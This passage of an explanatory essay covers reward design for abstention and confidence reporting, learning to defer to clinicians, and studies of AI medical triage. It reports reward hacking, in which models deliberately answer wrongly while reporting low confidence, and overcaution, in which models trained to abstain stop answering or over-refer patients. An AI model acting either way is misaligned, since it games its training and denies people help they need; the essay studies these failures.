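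KARL estimates the model's ability during training. If at least one response in a group is right, abstentions score −1, the same as wrong answers. If none is right, abstentions score 1. To avoid the trap, KARL scores both abstentions and wrong answers 0 on half of the questions in the first stage of training. When all the questions in that stage used this simpler reward, the model permanently stopped abstaining, because it never produced an abstention for the second stage to reinforce.

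On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, KARL's version of Llama got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong. The version trained with the fixed three-level reward got 39.0% right and 4.0% wrong. KARL's extra right answers outweigh its extra errors only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 3.4 times the reward for a right one.

TIAR changes the credit for abstaining to 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. Adding this directly to the reward also changed the group's average and weakened the signal for right answers, so Pan and colleagues add it after normalization. Their method beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 data sets, with almost the same accuracy, but they ran each version only once, so the result is hardly distinguishable from chance.

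Each of these methods implies a threshold for answering, although none starts from the cost of an error. With TIAR it remains 50%, because the credit for abstaining, 1 − 2*p*, exceeds the average score for answering, 2*p* − 1, only when *p* is below one half. The starting credit in AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 implies about 25%. With KARL, if a group has eight responses and the other seven are all attempted answers, answering scores better than abstaining once *p* exceeds about 20%. That threshold is low for medical advice, and it would fall further if the developer sampled more responses per group. Pan and colleagues mention a rival method in which the user states a risk level *t* and the credit becomes 2*t* − 1, which puts the threshold at exactly *t*. But training still rewards abstaining, so a high *t* could again cause a collapse.

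### Scoring confidence and applying the threshold later

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and adds a *confidence report*, its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. The operator applies the threshold at deployment. If a wrong answer does 4.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the system shows the answer only when the reported confidence is above 82% and otherwise shows "I don't know". A hospital can change the threshold without retraining the model.

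For this to work, the reward has to make accurate reports pay. A *proper scoring rule* gives the best average score to someone who reports their true belief. One example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If *c* is the reported confidence and α is the weight on being right, the combined reward is

$$R = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \big(c - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\big)^2$$

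When an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$\alpha p - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when the model reports *c* = *p* and costs it points otherwise, so accurate reporting is always best. The other terms determine whether it pays to be right. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, but could also give an answer that it knows is wrong:

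| Weight α | Tries and reports 30% | Answers wrongly on purpose and reports 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.21 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0 |

With a low weight, the model scores better by giving a bad answer and correctly reporting that it is bad than by trying to answer well. Tan, Lin and colleagues found in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) that models do learn to do this on some questions when the reward allows it. A weight of 1 is enough to make trying the better choice, but Che and colleagues recommend more than 1. At 1, the average reward is *p*², which is almost flat near zero, so a model that is almost always wrong on a type of question would gain very little by improving. Raising its chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% would add only 0.0003 points, compared with 0.0103 at a weight of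 2.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a weight of exactly 1 in their method, RLCR. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 40% of questions correctly before training, so it was not in the flat region on most questions. They trained it on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. After training for correctness alone, it got 63.0% right, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. With RLCR, it got 62.1% right, and the gap was 3 points.

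On six other data sets, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 21 points with RLCR and 46 points when training rewarded only correctness. A hospital that applied an 82% confidence threshold to such a model on unfamiliar cases could be badly misled, so it would first have to check the model's stated confidence against outcomes for its own patients.

Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a weight of 2 on the same kind of mixture that had earlier led it to stop answering. With the 82% threshold, *coverage* (the share of questions it answers) rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. The researchers also found that the score must vary with the reported confidence at every level. In a simulation where all reports below the threshold scored the same, overconfident reports fell to the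 threshold and stayed there.

This reward is closely related to the error penalties discussed earlier. Imagine that the model takes the quiz that Kalai and colleagues propose at every confidence target *t* at once, and that it counts as answering whenever its report is above *t*. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*). Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the results with any positive weights gives a reward that encourages both accuracy and honest reports. With weights of 2(1 − *t*), the total is

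$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \ \text{ if right}, \qquad -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2 \ \text{ if wrong}$$

which is exactly the RLCR reward. These weights count low targets more than high ones. Equal weights give *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, so an error at 95% confidence loses about 2.0 points instead of 0.9. In the experiments, rewards of this harsher type tended to make models less confident than the others did. A developer who expects to use high thresholds might accept that.

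### Whether a stated confidence measures correctness

A confidence report is useful only if it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In the four models without extended reasoning, a right answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one in only 53–65% of comparisons, where 50% would be chance. The ratings better predicted whether the model would give the user its answer, typically by 13 percentage points. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

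The probability that a model assigns to its chosen option, read from its output before it writes anything about confidence, did better. It separated right from wrong answers in 62–80% of comparisons and was not consistently biased toward predicting whether the model would commit to an answer. So a developer who asks an ordinary model how sure it is, and applies a threshold to the reply, may mostly learn how willing the model is to answer.

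This is a reason to train models to report their confidence rather than to give up on those reports. The models in Kumaran's study had no special training in stating their confidence. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance after training for correctness alone, but in 69% of comparisons after RLCR, which is a clear but modest improvement. The results from Che and colleagues don't settle the matter, because that study used a small added program to read confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking the model to state it.

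*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also found that models use only a few values when they write their confidence, even after RLCR. If a model only ever writes 70% or 90%, thresholds of 75% and 85% produce the same behavior, and the hospital has less control than it thinks. The paper's alternative reserves two symbols, one for high confidence and one for low, and measures the model's relative probability of choosing each. This gives a continuous number that the developer can train directly instead of through a reward. On mathematics and programming problems, it gave better accuracy and calibration than methods that rely on written confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) instead changes the confidence the model is trained to state, basing it partly on the share of several attempts that were right.

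On current evidence, a trained confidence report is a better basis for medical advice than an adaptive credit. Both can avoid the collapse, but only the report lets the operator set the threshold according to how serious an error would be. But the report depends entirely on calibration, which was much worse on unfamiliar questions. An adaptive credit may be good enough for a general search assistant, where errors are about equally serious and nobody needs to adjust the threshold.

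The report leaves some choices in training, since a model that can ask questions or order tests still has to learn when to do so. If asking isn't worthwhile in most training cases, training might also discourage it in the cases where it is, just as refusal spread to the easy questions. Che and colleagues did not test this, but a developer could check for it by tracking how often the model asks when the reply is known to matter.

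For the man with the tight chest, confidence in the most likely answer is also the wrong number to report, because it doesn't show how dangerous the alternatives are. It would be better to train the model to report the probability that he is having a heart attack, and send him to hospital if that probability is above 4.8%. The model can't change whether he is having one, so it can't improve its score by being wrong on purpose. The reward for this report therefore needs no correctness term.

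That also makes it safe to use the logarithmic score, which is ln(*c*) if the event happens and ln(1 − *c*) if it doesn't. Damani and colleagues avoid it for answers because it can reward deliberate errors, but it suits rare dangers better than the Brier score. The Brier score penalizes reporting 2% when the truth is 8% as much as reporting 52% when the truth is 58%, although only the first mistake would keep him at home. The logarithmic score penalizes the first mistake about seven times as much as the second.

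## Handing a case to a person

A system can use a confidence threshold to decide which cases to keep, but the right threshold depends on what happens to the cases it hands over. If a medical system defers to a doctor, the doctor may also be wrong, and may not see the patient for days. The value of deferring is therefore the value of the doctor's handling of the case, minus any harm or expense caused by the handover.

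### The deferral rule

Suppose an error costs *L* points, the model is right with probability *p*, and the clinician is right with probability *q*. A handover costs *h*, which covers the clinician's time and the patient's wait. Keeping the case has an expected cost of *L*(1 − *p*), and handing it over has one of *L*(1 − *q*) + *h*. The model should hand over when

$$L(q-p) > h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < q - \frac{h}{L}$$

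Suppose an error loses 10 points, a handover loses 1 and the clinician is right 90% of the time. Handing over then has an expected loss of 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 2 points. A model that is right 85% of the time has an expected loss of 1.5 if it answers, so it should keep the case and save 0.5. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected loss of 3, so it should hand the case over and save 1. The two options break even at 80%, so a model that is right between 80% and 90% of the time should keep the case even though the clinician is more likely to get it right.

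A fixed abstention credit can't reproduce this rule, because clinicians are much better at some cases than others. Suppose the model is 80% sure of its answer in both of these:

| | Rash, seen by a dermatologist | Vague tiredness, seen by a rushed generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician is right | 97% | 70% |
| Expected cost of keeping the case | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost of handing it over | 1.3 | 4 |
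| Better choice | Hand over | Keep |

A fixed credit for handing over a case sets a single confidence threshold, so the model either keeps both cases, which wastes 0.7 points, or hands over both, which wastes 2. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, the correct credit is −0.3 for the rash case and −3 for the tiredness case.

A handover also works like a diagnostic test whose result is the clinician's decision, so the testing thresholds apply to it. For the man with the tight chest, suppose a missed heart attack counts as 20, a needless hospital trip as 1 and a GP visit as about 0.05. Suppose also that his GP would catch 85% of heart attacks and send half of the other patients to hospital, roughly in line with the Dutch figures given earlier. "See your GP" is then the best advice if his chance of a heart attack is between about 3% and 13%. Below that he should stay at home,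 and above it he should go straight to hospital, because the GP's misses would do more harm than the needless trips she prevents. Counting the delay from seeing the GP first would lower the upper limit.

### Learning where the expert is better

To apply the rule, a system needs an estimate of *q* for each case. Researchers call the problem of learning to make this estimate while also learning to answer *learning to defer*. Chow's rule, described earlier, gives every rejected case the same penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced that fixed penalty with one based on the errors of the person who takes over. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits them with introducing the problem.

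Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a training method that needs only the true answers and a sample of the expert's past decisions. The system has a classifier, which picks an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should decide. Training can't minimize the number of errors directly, because that number changes in jumps and gives no direction for small adjustments. Their substitute treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For a case with true answer *y*, the loss is

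$$-\log P(y) - \mathbf{1}[\text{expert was right}]\,\log P(\text{defer})$$

Every training case pushes up the score of the true answer, and cases that the expert got right also push up the score of "defer". Suppose that, among cases of some type, the most likely answer is right 70% of the time and the expert is right 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the system gives the most likely answer a score of 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and "defer" a score of 0.9/1.9, or 47%. The system therefore defers, which is the right choice if handovers have no drawbacks and all errors are equally bad. If handovers do have drawbacks, or some errors are worse than others, a developer can account for this by weighting the cases.

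Later work relaxed the method's requirements. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives a way to choose which cases to show the expert, so that the system can learn from few examples where the expert goes wrong. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) lets the system choose among several people. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) offers a substitute loss that yields an error-free division of labor between model and expert if the system can represent one.

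*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to medicine with a system called CoDoC. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged and uses past cases to learn for which of the AI's scores clinicians were more accurate than the AI. On records from a British breast screening program, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, missed no more cancers and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5–15% with three of the five AI systems tried. The tests used old records, so the clinicians had given their opinions in ordinary practice, not while working through a stream of cases that an AI had found difficult.

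### A fallback with no stated value

Without records of an expert's decisions, someone has to choose the value of a handover. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, let a model abandon a problem partway through its written reasoning. A small added program reads the model's internal state at each step and estimates the probability that its final answer will be right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and quitting earns a fixed reward that represents the value of the fallback, such as a human expert or a stronger model. The model quits when the estimated probability falls below that reward.

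On competition mathematics, the small model Phi-3 normally got 16% of problems right. When it quit on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best rival method. But no expert attempted the abandoned problems. The researchers set the threshold to produce a chosen rate of quitting, so they didn't need to measure the value of a fallback.

By the deferral rule, the reward for quitting should be *q* − *h*/*L*. That is 0.8 for the clinician who is right 90% of the time and 0.6 for the one who is right 70% of the time. Davidov and colleagues treat the reward as a setting for the user to tune, and leave a reward that varies with the case to future work. (They also write that a lower reward makes the remaining answers more accurate. Their results show the opposite, since a lower reward makes the model quit less often.)

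### One reader or two

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence from practice, because many programs already have two radiologists read every scan. In Sweden's MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that scans scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. About 90% of scans needed only one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

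*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for 105,915 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the trial, as summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

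| | AI chooses one or two readers | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65–1.18). The trial had defined "no worse" as a ratio below 1.20, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just under that limit. Finding more cancers isn't a benefit in itself, since some would never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

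The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the routing. A person read every scan, so the trial is evidence for skipping a second reading rather than for letting the AI decide alone. ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI and radiologists read the same scans, comes closer to testing the AI on its own. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found about as many cancers as the standard reading (ratio 0.98, 0.93–1.04).

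The MASAI rule doesn't state how to weigh errors against the work of a second reading, but its cut-off of 10 implies a weighting, and a software update can change the rule's effect. In a retrospective comparison, the version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. With the newer version, the same rule would send more of those cancers to a second reader.

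### When the clinician has seen the model's answer

Doctors' accuracy on their own may be a poor estimate of *q*, because a handover often includes the model's opinion, which can make the doctor less accurate. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. In another experiment, 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers classified 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher share than for a system in clinical use, so readers might behave differently in practice.

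In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors trained in AI make the same mistake. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

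About 70% of participants consulted the AI's recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases. If those errors didn't affect accuracy in the other three, accuracy in the cases with errors must have fallen by about 29 percentage points. Both groups had taken the training course and had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the training helped or whether the doctors would have done better without AI.

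This can make deferring the worse choice. In the first example, the model was right 70% of the time and the clinician 90%, so handing over brought a net gain of 1 point. If seeing the model's answer lowers the clinician's accuracy to 75%, handing over reduces the expected penalty for errors by only 0.5 points but still deducts 1 point for the handover. The system could instead pass on the patient's history without a diagnosis, or reveal its diagnosis only after the clinician has recorded one.

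Hiding the model's answer can also lead to worse diagnoses, because the model may be the better diagnostician. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 74% on difficult written cases with ordinary reference sources and 76% when they also had GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. If *q* is lower than *p*, handing over the case isn't worthwhile, however easy it is. But written cases favor the model because they already contain the findings. A doctor who can examine the patient and order tests has information that a chatbot lacks, and as models improve, that information becomes the main reason to defer.

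Clinicians' own accuracy may also change once they get used to AI. In four Polish centers, endoscopists found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterward. Sánchez notes that the study compared two three-month periods, so differences between the patients in each period could explain some of the drop.

### A clinic where every case went to a doctor

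Google's AMIE is a chatbot that takes a patient's history and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AMIE at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* in October.

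One hundred patients completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, and 98 of them then saw a doctor or nurse practitioner. Clinic staff had already judged that none needed emergency care. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of clinical harm. No physician had to stop one, but with 100 conversations, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

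Supervisors spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six conversations.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

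The study tests how well a handover works but not when to make one, since AMIE handed over every patient. Even this planned handover often failed. Clinicians had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary in 16 of the 60 visits for which they returned a survey. They found the material helpful in 33 of the other 44. The arrangement also used more physician time than ordinary care, because one physician watched the conversation and another clinician saw the patient.

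A version of AMIE that handed over only some patients would need a way to detect when it was likely to be wrong. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount during a conversation whether or not its final list of diagnoses was right. That fall would therefore be a poor basis for deciding which patients need a doctor.

### The price of a longer queue

The delay caused by handing over a case depends on how many other cases are handed over. Suppose one clinician can review an average of ten cases an hour, and that arrivals and review times are random. If *n* cases arrive per hour, the average time from handover to decision is 1/(10 − *n*) hours, by standard queueing theory. An additional case also delays the cases behind it, so it adds a total of 10/(10 − *n*)² hours of waiting across all patients.

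Let the clinician's time cost 1 point per case and each hour of waiting cost 0.2. With an error cost of 10 and a clinician who is right 90% of the time, the rule gives:

| Handovers per hour | Average time to a decision | Waiting added by one more case | Handover cost | Hand over if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 1.08 | 79% |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 2.5 hours | 1.5 | 75% |
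| 9 | 1 hour | 10 hours | 3 | 60% |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 40 hours | 9 | 0% |

At nine cases an hour, a new patient waits one hour and adds nine hours to other people's waits. A reward that scores each case separately doesn't count those nine hours. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 1 for handing over would keep handing over every case where its confidence is below 80%, even with the clinician close to her limit. This is another reason to train the model to report probabilities and let the operator set the threshold, since the operator can then lower it as the queue grows. Putting the most urgent cases first would also reduce the harm from waiting.

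Clinicians are often near that limit. Brodeur and colleagues describe a worsening shortage of primary care doctors in almost every country. Germany's screening program requires two radiologists to read each scan, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Screening programs are short of radiologists and expect more work as guidelines extend screening to more age groups.

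### Waiting as a test

Waiting isn't always harmful, because many illnesses become easier to identify or go away with time. One of the two AMIE patients who missed their appointments no longer had symptoms by then.

Doctors sometimes give a patient with a cough or sore throat a prescription to use only if he doesn't improve within a few days. *Delayed antibiotic prescriptions for respiratory infections* (Spurling, Del Mar and colleagues, 2017) reviewed trials of this practice. About 93% of patients took antibiotics with an immediate prescription, 31% with a delayed one and 14% with none. Immediate antibiotics relieved some symptoms of sore throats and ear infections slightly better. The review found no difference in complications, but these are rare enough that the trials could have missed a small difference.

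The earlier pneumonia scores show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that over two days, 90% of patients with pneumonia get worse and 80% of the others don't, and that treating a sick patient late gains 80 points instead of 90. For a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia, treating only if he gets worse gains an average of 12.8 points, compared with 10 for treating him now. If the delay reduced the benefit to 50 points, waiting would gain only 7.4, so he should be treated now. Waiting is a very poor test for a heart attack, because delay destroys much of the benefit of treatment.

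Davidov and colleagues identify a similar benefit, the "option value of waiting", in a model's reasoning. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, the fallback is worth 0.5, and a model has a 34% chance of answering correctly. Under their rule it would quit. But if a little more reasoning would raise that chance to 90% in three cases out of ten and lower it to 10% in the other seven, the model should continue, then quit only if the chance falls. That earns an average of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, before any deduction for the extra reasoning, compared with 0.5 for quitting immediately.

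Waiting is safe only if the patient knows when to stop waiting. Doctors call giving these instructions *safety-netting*. Roger Neighbour, the British general practitioner who popularized the term in *The Inner Consultation* (1987), told doctors to consider what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. A chatbot can tell a patient all of this, though one of the AMIE supervisors had to step in to make part of it clear. Safety-netting gives the patient an answer now and hands the case to a person later if the illness takes a particular course. A benchmark that ends after one reply would have to credit the instructions for their expected effect, as it would a question. A chatbot that can send a message the next day could also check how the patient is.

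### Patients who cannot see a doctor

Telling patients to see a doctor helps only those who then see one. In the earlier example, the model is right 70% of the time and an error costs 10, so its own answer has an expected cost of 3, while seeing a doctor has an expected cost of 2. Suppose that patients who can't get an appointment decide for themselves and are right half the time, for an expected cost of 5. If a share *s* of patients see a doctor, a referral without an answer has an expected cost of 2*s* + 5(1 − *s*). That is less than 3 only if more than two thirds of patients see a doctor.

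The model can also give its best answer and recommend a doctor. If 80% of patients then see one, the average loss is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, compared with 2.6 for a referral alone. The answer could reassure some people who would otherwise have gone. In this example, though, a referral alone would be better only if the answer cut the share who see a doctor from 80% to below 40%.

A rubric that gives full marks for "see a doctor" assumes that everyone can do so without difficulty or expense, and a model trained on it will refer too often. The next section covers tests of whether chatbots send emergencies to hospital, but these score only the referral, not what the patient was able to do about it. An evaluator could give the model the same symptoms twice, once from a patient who lives next to a clinic and once from a patient who lives a day's travel from one. The second patient needs to know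 how likely the journey is to be necessary, what he can safely do at home, and which changes mean he should leave at once.

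## The error costs that current models act on

Researchers can infer the cost ratio a model acts on from the advice it gives, even when nobody states one. Much of the recent work on this began with a test of one consumer product.

### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes from 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care. They used 16 variants of each vignette and collected 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one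 of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the right level for each vignette, and in half of the vignettes they accepted either of two adjacent levels.

In the other half, only one level was right:

| Right level | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
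| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, sending the patients to less urgent care than they needed. It *over-triaged* 65% of patients who could stay at home, as DHInsights (2026) also reports. The abstract gives 35% for these patients in a sentence about failures, but that is the share ChatGPT Health got right. It over-triaged them in 95% of responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, and in 34% when it included test results.

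ChatGPT Health was too cautious with the mildest cases and not cautious enough with the most serious ones. A scale with four levels has three thresholds, and each can imply a different cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, found needless emergency referrals in about 10% of the 512 responses for non-emergencies. According to the published counts, nearly all of these referrals, about 50, were for patients who needed to see a doctor fairly soon. ChatGPT Health often told people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but hardly ever told them to go to hospital.

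The 52% comes from only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. When the researchers added four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 cases. One of the journal's referees pointed out that the variants hardly changed the advice, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer independent tests.

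In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanation mentioned raised carbon dioxide, an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough. It then offered reassurance because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes this pattern as common in the missed emergencies. One would expect it from a model that detects the danger but needs a high probability of an emergency before it sends anyone to hospital. However, a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its choice.

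### Objections to the answer format

According to Pulse, a publication for British doctors, an OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use the service. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the answer format matters, starting with an asthma case of their own. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

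An early version of the paper concluded that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. The researchers then ran the 60 original vignettes through six models, and the pattern reversed. On the four emergency vignettes, the results were:

| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 35% |
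| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as a miss told the patient to see a doctor the same day. Many added a conditional instruction, such as to go to the emergency department if a ketone test was high or the patient couldn't do one. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders filed this advice under "within 24–48 hours". The 50% figure therefore overstates the danger to patients who can follow the instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn their general claim that natural conversation rescues triage. They also acknowledge that their design can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how graders score it.

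These results are a good reason not to treat 52% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in ordinary use, but they don't show that the product was safe. A clinician who audited the answers disagreed that the asthma patients needed emergency care. However, the case for emergency care is strong in the version with test results, because raised carbon dioxide in an asthma attack can mean that breathing is about to fail. Without the symptoms-only asthma vignette, ChatGPT Health still missed 18 of 48 emergencies, or 38%.

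Before publication, Ramaswamy and colleagues told a referee who raised a similar objection that they chose fixed letters to make the results reproducible, had tried no other wording, and would list the format as a limitation. They also argued that real error rates are probably higher, since patients give less complete information than a vignette does. That is uncertain, because a real patient can also answer questions. They don't seem to have published a reply to the later critics.

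Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, looked for the effect inside three small open models. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity as they read a vignette. It predicted almost perfectly whether emergency care was an acceptable answer, whichever format the model had to answer in. The signal was weaker when the model picked a letter. Having to pick a letter made the smallest model less accurate and the other two more accurate, though one of those gains could be chance. In these models, the format seems to affect the choice of answer more than the reading of the case.

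### Inferring a cost ratio from advice

Yamin and colleagues separate those two steps by asking about them separately. Their method needs only the model's replies:

1. In one conversation, they give the model a vignette and ask for the probability that the patient needs emergency care, without mentioning costs or decisions.
2. In a new conversation, they give it the same vignette and ask whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.
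3. They repeat this for 1,248 variants, which include Ramaswamy and colleagues' additional cases.
4. They find the probability above which the model tends to answer yes.
5. They convert this threshold *p*\* into a cost ratio, (1 − *p*\*)/*p*\*.

Suppose a model estimates that six patients have a 2%, 5%, 8%, 12%, 30% and 70% chance of an emergency, and sends only the last three to hospital. Any threshold between 8% and 12% fits these decisions, so the model acts as if a missed emergency were between about 7 and 12 times as bad as a needless trip. Conversely, under the treatment threshold formula, a model that considered a missed emergency 10 times as bad would refer patients whose chance was above 1/(1 + 10), or 1 in 11. Real decisions don't always split cleanly at one probability, so the researchers fit a curve to them. A single threshold generally reproduced 80–100% of a model's decisions.

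To measure ability separately from caution, they used the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1, and the threshold for referral doesn't affect the score. The models in the main comparison scored 0.95–0.99. They included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health.

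Their decisions varied much more. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of other patients. Other models, which also weren't told how to weigh the two errors, caught 94–100% and needlessly referred 12–28%. Even a model at the worse end of both ranges would have missed 4 of the 64 emergencies, compared with ChatGPT Health's 33, and made 143 needless referrals, compared with its 50. That is about three more needless referrals for each additional emergency caught. ChatGPT Health's trade-off is therefore better only if a missed emergency is less than about three times as bad as a needless referral.

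Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against referral explains much of the under-triage. The evidence is suggestive, but the models they compared had different answer options. ChatGPT Health could choose "within 24–48 hours", while the other models had to answer yes or no. With the original four lettered options, the six models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested caught 83% of emergencies rather than 94–100%.

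Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a different threshold also can't explain the whole gap. At the same rate of needless referrals, a single threshold applied to GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did. ChatGPT Health may not have followed any consistent cost ratio. The researchers couldn't check because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or exact configuration.

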